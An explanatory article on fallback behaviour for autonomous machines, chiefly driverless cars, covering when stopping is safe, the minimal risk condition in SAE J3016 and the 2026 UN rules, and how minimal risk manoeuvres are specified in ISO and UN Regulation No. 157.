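# When stopping is dangerous: fallback actions for autonomous vehicles, drones and robots

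## Why stopping is treated as the safe default

An autonomous machine, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a factory robot, needs something to do when it cannot or should not continue its task. Engineers usually have it stop. This works well for a factory conveyor. When someone cuts the power, the belt stops within a few seconds, the rollers can no longer catch a sleeve, and the conveyor can be left like that for days. But if a car brakes to a halt in the middle lane of a motorway, its occupants are probably in more danger than before it stopped, because the traffic behind them is still moving at full speed.

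Both machines followed the same rule. Whether it works depends on facts about the machine and its surroundings that engineers seldom write down. Describing those facts requires some specific terms.

### Hazard, risk and safe state

Most of the terms come from functional safety, which Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, defines as the safety that active systems achieve when they respond to hazardous situations. The field's general standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2010). Part 4 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. For example, a conveyor's moving belt is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often hands come near it and how badly the rollers would injure them.

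Safety, in the same standard, means freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe machine may still carry some risk, as long as it stays below a threshold that society accepts. A safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk. Standards differ on what counts as harm. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that IEC includes damage to property and the environment, whereas ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, counts only injury to people.

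A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by going to a passive state, usually stopped or without power. A fail-operational machine keeps performing its essential function after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe state. Usage varies widely, and Stolte and colleagues proposed a formula to make it consistent. A system's operability *o(f)* under a combination of faults *f* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides it, and −1 otherwise. Fail-safe behaviour is *o(f)* = 0. Stolte and colleagues call a system with *o(f)* = 1 fail-operational only if it keeps its full nominal performance, and fail-degraded if it has less, like a car engine in limp-home mode. The wider sense of fail-operational, which covers both, is more useful for studying fallbacks, since a car that can manage only 30 km/h may still reach a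 lay-by.

A machine is fail-safe for particular faults, which is why the formula includes *f*. If its designers missed even one combination of faults, the machine as a whole cannot be called fail-safe.

In the same paper's steer-by-wire example, how a failure is classified depends on whether one considers a single motor or the whole steering system. Two electric motors push the steering rack. When one develops a fault, it applies no torque, so that motor has failed safe. This is harmless only because the other motor can still steer. The steering system as a whole is then fail-operational or fail-degraded, depending on how much torque the healthy motor can supply.

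### Driving systems and their fallbacks

A fallback action is what a machine does when it cannot or should not carry on with its task. Stopping is one option, but a car might also slow down, pull over, or continue at reduced performance to a better place to stop.

Many of the cases that follow involve driverless cars, which are driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. The engineering body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, grades driving automation by level and places ADS features at Levels 3 to 5. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

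Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. ACT Research's *What is Operational Design Domain* gives the J3016 wording, which is deliberately open-ended. An ODD usually covers roads, weather, speeds and places. Leaving the ODD is a common reason for a fallback and doesn't involve a fault, since a car that is working perfectly may meet fog that its designers excluded from the ODD.

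Remote assistance is help from a remote person who answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a course. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explains that J3016 separates this from remote driving, in which the remote person takes control. The same revision of J3016 introduced a "failure mitigation strategy", a last-resort function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop if a Level 3 driver goes too long without taking back the controls, or if a failure or outside event incapacitates the ADS.

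### Five premises

The reasoning behind that choice is rarely spelled out in full. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two assumptions: that less motion means less risk of an accident, and that the surroundings will be able to adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. It also describes the usual advice for a car with a mechanical failure or degraded sensors, which is to stop as soon as possible and wait until someone resolves the problem. That advice relies on more than these two assumptions. The full argument is as follows.

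1. The machine's own motion is the main source of harm.
2. The machine can come to rest from where it is without doing harm.
3. Once at rest, it stays stable without power or control.
4. The people and machines around it can adapt to it.
5. Help arrives before harm builds up.

Therefore, when the machine cannot or should not carry on, it should stop.

A little arithmetic shows where each premise enters. Let *C* be the harm to expect if the machine carries on, *D* the harm to expect while it comes to rest, *r* the rate at which harm accrues once it is at rest, and *T* the exposure time, meaning how long it stays there before someone recovers it or it resumes. Stopping is the better choice when

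*D* + *r* × *T* < *C*.

If motion is the main source of harm, *C* is large and most of it disappears at standstill. *D* is small if the machine can come to rest harmlessly. *r* stays low if the machine is stable and its surroundings can adapt to it, and *T* is short if help arrives promptly. The length of the wait matters unless *r* is exactly zero, which is rare because a stopped machine nearly always takes up some space or attention, and the burden on those nearby accumulates over time.

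The conclusion needs all five premises, because for each one there is a machine that meets only the other four and is dangerous to stop.

Stopping an extractor fan that draws solvent fumes out of a workshop makes nobody safer, even if the fan can coast to rest and stay put, the workers can leave the room, and a repairer is on the way. The blades sit behind a grille and hurt nobody. The danger comes from the fumes, and the workers breathe more of them on their way out if the fan has stopped.

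The motion of a crane carrying a load on a long cable is dangerous, but if the trolley stops abruptly, the load keeps swinging and may hit someone before it settles. Even a gentle stop can be dangerous if the crane is holding scrap steel with an electromagnet, because the steel will fall if the stop also cuts the current to the magnet.

A car stopped in the middle lane may have braked smoothly, and it needs no power to stay where it is. A recovery truck may be ten minutes away, but a following driver may not see the car in time. A lift stuck between floors endangers nobody outside it, and its brakes will hold indefinitely. Its passengers are merely annoyed after ten minutes, but they are in serious trouble after a day without water or medicine.

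The conveyor meets every condition for stopping safely because people prepared for it in advance. They bolted the conveyor to a level floor, put guards around it, taught the staff to keep clear and arranged for a technician to be on shift. An autonomous vehicle operates in places that nobody has prepared in this way.

### What makes the default attractive

Engineers still have good reasons to want a simple stop. One is that the same command can be used for a broken sensor, a software crash or a situation nobody foresaw, so the machine does not have to diagnose the problem first. Researchers who train learning agents often make a similar assumption about the null action, the option of doing nothing at a given step.

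A stop also needs few working parts. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, describes a typical protection system as a sensor, programmable electronics and an output relay that drives the actuators. If a machine runs too fast, the relay removes power from its motor, and the machine is then slowed mostly by friction and gravity. A diagnostic device can trigger a second switch-off if the system detects an internal failure.

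*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg et al., 2023) describes a more complex fallback, an architecture meant to bring a car with a severe fault, such as a power steering failure, to a safe state among other vehicles. The system must first detect the fault, locate it, and estimate its type and size. It feeds the result into an internal model of the damaged car, which a controller uses to optimise the manoeuvre. Any of these stages can fail, and each must work when another part of the car has already failed.

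Stopping is also easier to verify in advance than a more complex response. Until the 1980s, Lundteigen writes, safety systems did their logic with electromechanical relays, whose behaviour engineers found relatively transparent and easy to verify. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to verify, and a fault could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it. An engineer can test whether a relay opens when it should by pressing a button many times, and then estimate how often it will fail. IEC 61508 sorts such estimates into four safety integrity levels. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) explains that, for a function a plant rarely calls on, the strictest level requires an average probability of dangerous failure of less than one in 10,000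 per demand. It is much harder to produce such a figure for a vehicle that has to find a good place to pull over.

A stop also limits what a faulty controller can do. A controller that has lost track of the world can command almost any motion, and once its motors have no power it can command none. Fowler's account of risk reduction helps to show what this is worth. He writes the risk reduction that a set of safety functions actually delivers as

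δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l),

where δR(max) is what the functions would achieve if they never failed, δR(l) is what is lost when they fail to act, and δR(c) is the new risk they create by acting corruptly, for instance at the wrong time. For a stop function, corrupt action mostly means stopping when there was no need. On a conveyor that costs some production and harms nobody, so δR(c) is close to zero, and engineers can afford a hair trigger. This is a real advantage, but it is not independent of the argument above. A needless stop is cheap only where stopping is harmless, and so this attraction holds on the same conditions as the five premises.

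### Emergency stops and the standards behind them

Treating a stop as safe is a habit older than autonomous machines. An emergency stop button on a press or conveyor is meant to end dangerous movement, and the simplest way to do that is to cut the power. Designers of safety controls for machinery still treat loss of power as the safe state, according to *Fault tolerance*, a page from Pilz, which supplies such controls. A standard on the Czech site nlfnorm.cz, which refers to the ISO 13577 series on industrial furnaces, states, "Safe state shall be realized by de-energized circuits only." This makes sense for a gas burner, because a fuel valve that needs current to stay open will shut when the current fails. But Pilz calls the general rule a "dogma" and warns that a hard stop may create further hazards, which the risk analysis has to consider.

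The functional safety standards were never so strict. Fowler notes that IEC 61508 has its roots in the process industries, where a protection system may put a plant into a safer state even if this interrupts normal work. He distinguishes such systems from safety-related control systems, which keep equipment safe while it keeps operating. The introduction to the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), says the concept of "fail safe" may have value where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but rejects it as inappropriate for the full range of systems the standard covers. The 2010 edition accepts fail-safe principles where a design meets the relevant requirements. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition.

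Both editions define a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, and both note that in some situations this state lasts only while the equipment is under continuous control, which may be needed briefly or indefinitely. The note covers machines that, unlike a conveyor, have to keep working to stay safe.

Road vehicle engineers inherited an equally broad definition. ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk in case of a failure, in the wording that the European project FAME records as the current consensus in *Safe state* (2025). Stolte and colleagues list the standard's own examples of operating modes, which include "system active" and "degraded operation" as well as "system off". The stopped condition in which a car ends a trip it cannot complete has a separate name, the minimal risk condition. Reschka and Maurer, quoted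 in *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018), go further and apply the term "safe state" to ordinary driving. By their definition, a vehicle is in a safe state when it drives itself within its functional limits, at a safe speed and a safe distance from others.

Bagschik and colleagues apply this to a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph while a parked van hides two people waiting to cross. They derive the safety goal of approaching at an adequate speed. The car must be able to stop for the pedestrians, but the safe state they want it to maintain is a moving one. Stolte and colleagues say that even when a car has pulled over after a fault, looking at the car alone is not enough to judge its state safe, because other road users may have to adapt to it.

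## What "minimal risk condition" means in driving standards

Makers want a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) when it abandons a trip. SAE International's J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring the vehicle after a fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

The definition only requires a stop that makes a crash less likely, although "minimal" suggests the lowest risk available. It also leaves out every harm other than a crash. For example, a car parked across the gates of a fire station with its hazard lights on may face little risk of a collision but still block fire engines. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, has nearly the same wording but refers to the risk of "a collision or other loss", which could include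 a delayed fire engine.

### The line between Level 3 and Level 4

SAE also uses the MRC to separate Level 3 from Level 4, which differ in who responds when something goes wrong. A Level 3 car needs a fallback-ready user, meaning a person prepared to take over. When the ADS meets a problem, it asks this person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives on or, if that seems unwise, brings the car to an MRC. In one of SAE's examples, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, and the person steers around the scene and continues the trip, so no MRC is necessary.

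At Level 4, the automated driving system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. SAE's example is a driverless car in a city centre that develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance.

Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder next to the car, but SAE still classifies them as Level 3 because they cannot guarantee an MRC throughout their ODD. The level reflects the role the designers intended for the system, not how it performs in a particular case, so a Level 4 car that fails to reach an MRC is still classified as Level 4.

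How demanding Level 4 is then depends on what counts as an MRC. A car needs little more than working brakes to meet the standard if any stop counts, but much more if it has to get out of traffic.

### Whether a stop in a traffic lane counts

According to a note in SAE's definition, the form of the MRC at Levels 4 and 5 depends on the failure, the ODD and the operating conditions at the time. The car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes or return to its depot. SAE gives the example of a high-speed freeway feature that moves out of the active lanes before stopping, but does not make this a rule. SAE meant J3016 to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and the document places no requirements on driving systems.

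Elsewhere in J3016, however, SAE seems to assume that a stop in the lane does not count as an MRC. It says that some Level 3 features can reach an MRC when there is a clear shoulder alongside, but not when there is no shoulder. A car can stop in its lane either way, so if that were enough for an MRC, the missing shoulder would make no difference.

The failure mitigation strategy, J3016's last-resort stop, adds to the confusion. It also brings the car to a halt in its path, but SAE classes it as a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS, and distinguishes it from an MRC. If two cars braked to a halt in the same lane at the same rate, one stopped by its ADS and the other by its failure mitigation strategy, only the first would be in an MRC. The distinction would make no difference to a driver coming up behind.

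### Attainable and expected conditions

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed a solution to this problem in a 2022 essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. He had earlier suggested ranking the places where a vehicle might stop, from an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. Such a ranking shows which places are better, but not when stopping in a worse one is excusable.

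Smith distinguishes two kinds of MRC. The attainable MRC is the state the car can reach given the constraints in its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state it should reach given the same constraints, except those in the ADS. He thinks that J3016 currently defines the attainable MRC, but that people who use the term, including those who wrote J3016, often mean the expected one.

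The distinction is easy to put in symbols, although Smith does not do so. Let *W* be the set of stopping places that a fully working ADS could reach in this car, on this road, at this moment. Let *A* be the set that the actual ADS can reach. Write *R*(*x*) for the harm to expect from getting to place *x* and waiting there, which is the *D* + *r* × *T* of the earlier inequality. Then

*R*(expected) = the lowest *R*(*x*) for any *x* in *W*,

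*R*(attainable) = the lowest *R*(*x*) for any *x* in *A*.

Every place in *A* is also in *W*, so the attainable condition is at least as risky as the expected one. Any extra risk comes from the driving system's shortcomings.

Smith tests the idea on three Level 4 cars, each of which stops in an active lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help.

If a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, even with a perfect ADS. In that case, stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected MRC, so the gap between them is zero.

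Another car is working properly on a narrow road when a blizzard or a crash makes the road impassable. Here too, the car can stop in its lane and is expected to do so.

The last car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so its ADS can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may well be the best this ADS can do, which makes it the attainable MRC. But the wheels, steering and brakes still work and the shoulder is available, so a working ADS would have stopped there. That stop is the expected MRC, and the ADS has failed to achieve it.

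Under J3016, all three cars could count as having reached an MRC. Smith would exclude the car that hit the deer, at least when judging its level of automation. He still thinks that car should keep the risk as low as it can, which means not driving blind to the shoulder. He doesn't think the failure always deserves blame, although he suspects that in many such cases the designers provided too little redundancy. He also considers the comparison with a human driver, who might stop in the lane after a heart attack or after being blinded by a deer strike. We accept this from people because nobody can design them differently, but engineers do design driving systems and are already trying to build ones that can withstand the loss of hardware.

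Smith concludes from this that when a trip cannot or should not continue, the minimum expected MRC is a stop outside the active lanes, unless the surroundings or something in the vehicle other than its ADS prevents it. This minimum is the same at every level, but the human driver has to achieve it at Level 3 and the ADS has to at Level 4.

### Why Level 3 disappears without a floor

Smith's main argument for the floor is that without it, the definition of Level 4 is circular. If an MRC were whatever state a given ADS can reach in its circumstances, any ADS that can stop at all would always reach its MRC, because wherever it stopped would by definition be the right place. Reaching an MRC without human help is what distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3, so every ADS that reliably stops would be at Level 4, leaving none at Level 3.

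This would reclassify what Smith calls the quintessential Level 3 feature. If the driver ignores its requests to take over, the feature at least stops the car, but it does not consistently move it to the shoulder. Its makers could claim a higher level by arguing that a stop in the lane is the MRC for a system that can only stop in its lane.

SAE has a partial answer to Smith's objection, since J3016 treats a stop made because the driver is unresponsive as a failure mitigation strategy, not an MRC. But this depends on which part of the car performs the stop. A manufacturer could move the same braking routine from the vehicle's software into the ADS, and a driver behind would see no difference, so the objection still stands.

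The floor has its own weakness. It requires a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, and Smith admits that this line is tricky to draw "both in theory and in practice". He asks whether a brake actuator belongs to the ADS, and whether the answer changes if a conventional car would have the same actuator. In a vehicle designed for automation from the start, all the systems may be closely integrated. SAE acknowledges the same problem in J3016, where its model separates the ADS from the vehicle even though the two may share processors or code.

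Smith replies that J3016 already separates the ADS from the vehicle when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle, and that it is natural to think of the ADS as the driver and the rest as the car. That analogy works well for the deer strike, because sensors do the job of a driver's eyes, but less well for electrical power. Smith holds that if an ADS without an adequate backup supply loses main power, the expected MRC does not change. The car should still reach the shoulder, and the ADS has failed if it cannot. This follows only if the missing backup counts as a defect of the ADS. If the power supply belongs to the vehicle, its loss is a constraint like a broken driveshaft, and a stop in the lane becomes acceptable. A manufacturer could then lower the standard for its own product by choosing which components count as part of the vehicle, which is what the floor was meant to prevent. Regulators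 who adopted Smith's floor would need to list which components belong to the ADS and which to the vehicle.

### Robotaxis that pause for help

A robotaxi may also stop mid-trip to get advice. Smith returned to his proposal in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo robotaxis stopped in San Francisco during a power outage. He quoted a question he had raised earlier the same year about what such a car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches an MRC, he would class it as Level 4. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is "arguably" the better label. When he first raised the question, he wrote that he did not know which of these Waymo's system did.

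This kind of pause fits poorly into J3016, because an MRC is for a trip that cannot or should not continue, and the waiting robotaxi is meant to drive on as soon as someone answers. If the answer takes ten minutes, drivers behind the car face the same obstacle for ten minutes as if it were waiting for a tow truck, yet its makers might say that it has not begun a fallback and so does not need to reach an MRC. Smith's test handles this case better than the J3016 definition does. The road is open and the vehicle works, so the reason for the stop lies in the ADS, and the car should have waited somewhere else.

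The Level 3 label is harder to defend. A Level 3 car has a person ready to take over the driving, but a robotaxi may have only a passenger in the back and a remote assistant who gives advice. Calling it Level 3 would imply a human fallback that does not exist. The car may be more accurately described as a Level 4 design that does not meet Level 4 requirements, which is consistent with Smith's remark that a failure need not mean misclassification.

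### The UN rules of June 2026

J3016 is voluntary, but the UN regulations of June 2026 can have legal force. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for other countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

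Even after the vote, governments have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted under the treaty unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

Both texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which confusingly has the same initials as the older one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises papers on vehicle regulation, one of the last changes the drafters proposed before the vote was to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The idea is much the same as SAE's. An ADS that cannot or should not carry on falls back to a condition in which the vehicle has stopped. "Mitigated" is more accurate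 than "minimal", since it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. Smith nevertheless calls it unfortunate that J3016 may adopt the new term. He doesn't say why. One possible reason is that almost any stop mitigates some risk, whereas "minimal" prompts readers to ask whether a better stop was available.

The rules set out when an ADS has to reach this condition. A paper that the UK submitted in September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses the main occasions:

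- a collision or a fault
- an exit from the ODD
- a remote command that disables the feature
- a failed attempt to hand control to a person

The same paper lists questions that the UK still considers open after the vote: how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what obligations remain once the vehicle has reached it.

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft regulation also contained a duty to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on how to read that paragraph, states that a vehicle may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others must adjust their speed. These are ordinary manoeuvres that end within seconds or minutes. A car that has stopped in a lane to wait for recovery forces others to adjust for much longer, and it is not usefully taking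 part in traffic. Such a stop arguably breaches the duty whenever the car could have reached a shoulder. That reading would come close to Smith's floor, but the word "unreasonable" does not guarantee it.

The rules' general standard might also prevent an ADS from leaving a working car in a live lane, because the ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, who would not normally do that. But Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft in February, called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers, objected that regulators cannot currently quantify it.

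The Alliance also objected to a passage in the draft that required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed otherwise. The Alliance pointed out that this requirement seems to depend on help being nearby and arriving at once, whereas emergency response times vary widely across the United States. A car that could have moved slowly to the verge might then wait in the lane until an officer arrives.

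### The dispute over where vehicles may come to rest

The rules specify when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how the vehicle reaches it or what its end state should be, according to a July 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. This fits the rules' general approach. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case (the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

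The debate about end states has therefore moved to a separate guidance document, which the forum is due to adopt in March 2027. The experts drafting it intend it to explain the rules without adding obligations. In April 2026 they recommended leaving out the passage on end states. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they had not fully explored how fallbacks would differ between vehicles with and without a fallback user, and they preferred to wait for the next phase of work rather than speculate.

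The July proposal would restore most of the passage. It describes a vehicle that has stopped completely with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The possible end states range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot. The text adds that the process will vary with the situation and with "system capabilities", which brings in the attainable condition. If a system can only stop in its lane, that limitation could be used to justify stopping there, which is the excuse Smith wanted to rule out.

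In September Canada proposed another change, which would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. The requirement to select is more interesting because the ADS would have to compare resting positions rather than merely stop.

In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE wrote that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules when they leave their ODD. It rejected the suggestion that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard.

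But a regulator may never learn whether they succeed. Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to reach a necessary mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), another April proposal, notes that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe location, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe location. Manufacturers also do not have to report conflicts with other road users that occur during the condition. A car could therefore stop just beyond a blind bend and cause several near misses without its manufacturer having to report them.

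The experts working on the guidance considered this problem in July and postponed it. They removed provisions on the chosen stop location from the guidance on reporting failures, and agreed to study in the next phase how a stopping place might contribute to a collision before the vehicle moves away. They also added an example of a failure to reach the condition, in which the ADS does not go to a safe state in the way the manufacturer defined in its safety case. Regulators can check this, but the manufacturer writes the definition, so a stop in the lane counts as a success if the safety case provides for it. The main protection against the circularity that Smith identified in J3016 is that an assessor might reject such a safety case before the car goes on sale.

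Better crash reports would help only a little. Consumer Reports wants any US reporting scheme to record whether the ADS began a fallback to an MRC, whether it used remote assistance, and how many miles were driven, so that regulators can calculate rates. The minimum data it lists do not include where the vehicle stopped.

The mitigated risk condition is on the agenda for the next phase of the UN work. The first meeting of that phase starts on 7 December 2026 in The Hague, and draft amendments are due by January 2029.

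### Minimal and acceptable risk

Even a clear rule about shoulders would leave some stopped cars in danger. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that an MRC is only the least risky state available in the situation and need not be safe. Let *L* be the highest risk that society will accept. A car in an MRC has reached the lowest *R*(*x*) it can, but this may still be above *L*.

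By Smith's test, the ADS in the car with the broken driveshaft has done everything right, because the attainable and expected conditions are the same. But the passengers are still sitting in a live lane in heavy traffic. Smith's distinction helps to decide whether the driving system failed, but an acceptance threshold is still needed to decide whether the result is tolerable.

For private cars, Kröger and Brettin rate a stop in a motorway lane as the most worrying, because of the speed difference between the car and the traffic. A hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, though even that may be too much. In towns, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. These judgements seem reasonable, but they rest on argument rather than crash data, and Kröger and Brettin describe the risk levels in their diagrams as illustrative.

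They also considered what happens after the stop. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they drew decision trees for five of nearly 30 reasons a car might abandon its trip. One conclusion was that a stop on the shoulder may not stay safe enough to be an acceptable MRC, because the traffic around it can change, for example between three and eight in the morning.

This makes it important to get the car moving again, but Kröger and Brettin find that existing rules give little guidance on how to do so. Under EU law, a fully automated vehicle may leave its MRC only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. They find no guidance for cases where the cause remains and someone has to remove the car. They cite earlier work by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who would judge an MRC acceptable only after considering how often vehicles resort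 to it, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves it. The last two factors correspond to *r* and *T* in the case for stopping. Frequency matters because a risk that is tolerable once a year may be intolerable every day.

Kröger and Brettin conclude that a remote operator may have to choose between leaving a car where it is and moving it when both carry an unacceptable risk, and that either choice could have legal consequences. For example, an operator may find a damaged car in a motorway lane and consider moving it to the shoulder. On the way, the connection could drop, or the car could swerve into a faster lane and stop there. Drivers who had expected it to stay still might also react badly.

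They suggest dealing with this before the trip begins, by limiting the ODD to places where a fallback would end at an acceptable level of risk. Under this approach, a car should not drive itself across a long bridge with no shoulder if it could only stop there in fast traffic, even if it is capable of crossing.

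## How a vehicle gets to its stopping place

A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is an automated manoeuvre intended to bring a vehicle to an MRC. After a trigger such as a fault or an exit from the ODD, the ADS chooses a type of stop, carries it out and holds the vehicle at a standstill until the trip resumes or a recovery crew arrives. Getting to the stopping place is itself risky, and sometimes the risks outweigh the benefit of stopping there.

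### Types of manoeuvre

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), usually cited as ISO 23793-1, classifies MRMs for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It does not cover how failures are detected or the decision to begin an MRM. So many events can start one that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them.

BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, the original proposal for the standard, defines five types by where the car stops and whether it steers. The last column of this table adds what each type is likely to need in practice, which the proposal does not list.

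| Type | Where the car stops | Controls | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Wherever its path takes it | Speed only | Brakes, and power to apply them |
| In-lane stop | In the lane it was using | Speed and steering | Also steering, and a view of the lane or a recently stored path |
| Adjacent-lane stop | In the next lane | Speed and steering | Also side and rear sensors, and indicators |
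| Shoulder stop | On the shoulder | Speed and steering | Also a map or sensors that can confirm the shoulder exists, is clear and is wide enough |
| Parking-lane stop | In a parking lane | Speed and steering | Also a way to find a free space and steer into it precisely |

A car needs more working equipment to reach a better stopping place, and a car that needs an MRM has often just lost some. If its rear sensor has failed, it can still stop in its lane, but it may not be able to tell whether a lorry is coming up behind it in the next lane.

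A car whose perception has failed can follow the last path it computed, according to work by Ackermann and Winner cited in Karakaya's dissertation, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Technical University of Munich, 2024). This is only safe while the road ahead stays roughly as it was when perception failed, so it suits a stop that takes a few seconds better than a long drive to a lay-by.

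A car may also have to switch from one type of stop to another during the maneuver, which ISO's final draft (2024) covers in its own section. An in-lane stop might become a shoulder stop if a gap opens in the traffic. The reverse is more worrying, because a car whose steering fails while it is crossing to the shoulder can only stop in a straight line and may come to rest across two lanes. Braking in its original lane would have been safer, so the ADS needs to assess whether it can complete a lane change before it starts one.

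Karakaya describes a design with several stages that eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, proposed in 2019. Their example is a highway system for speeds up to 130 km/h. It can ask the driver to take over, slow to 80 km/h or stop in its lane, and can switch between these responses. The companies count driving at 80 km/h as a minimal risk condition, although SAE's definition excludes it because the car is still moving.

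ISO 23793-1 contains requirements and test procedures only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, which both leave the car in traffic. Kröger and Brettin describe a second part on shoulder stops, which take the car out of traffic. That part was still a draft when they wrote, so manufacturers did not yet have finished ISO tests for shoulder stops.

It is also debatable whether every straight stop counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing one. The car may still end up in a minimal risk condition, but so it might after any other manoeuvre. By this standard, a straight stop qualifies if the system has considered the traffic behind and found no better option, but not if it simply applies the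 brakes.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is much more specific about how the manoeuvre must proceed. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive cars on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version that entered into force in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Karakaya compares these systems to SAE's Level 3.

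Normally the MRM starts only after the system has asked the driver to take over. The system must make its request more insistent within 4 seconds, and it must wait at least 10 seconds from the request before starting the MRM. Until then it keeps driving. After a severe failure, the system may start the MRM at once. Karakaya calculates that the sequence from request to standstill takes about 14 seconds at 60 km/h and 19 seconds at 130 km/h. If the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that an MRM would end before the exit.

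The car must stop in the area that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". Possible areas include an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. Since the circumstances include system failures, this requirement is closer to Smith's attainable condition than to his expected one. The regulation also lets manufacturers set a maximum speed above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during an MRM, so a system that can only stop in its own lane cannot get approval for normal motorway speeds.

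The car normally waits at least 3 seconds after the MRM begins before making one of these lane changes, though it may go sooner if the hard shoulder is about to end. It switches from hazard lights to indicators while it moves across. It should aim not to make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. The regulation therefore allows slightly more disturbance to others in return for a better stopping place. Even if the rear sensors detect nothing, the system has to assume that a vehicle is approaching at the limit of their range. This is sensible because an empty reading may only mean that the other vehicle is too far away to detect.

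The MRM ends when the driver takes over or the car stops. The system then switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

### Braking and the driver behind

The regulation also requires the system to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during an MRM, except briefly or after a severe failure. This limit mainly benefits the driver behind.

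A car that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from speed *v* stops after a time *v*/*a* and a distance *v*²/(2*a*). From 30 m/s (108 km/h), it needs 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres at 4 m/s², or 15 seconds and 225 metres at 2 m/s².

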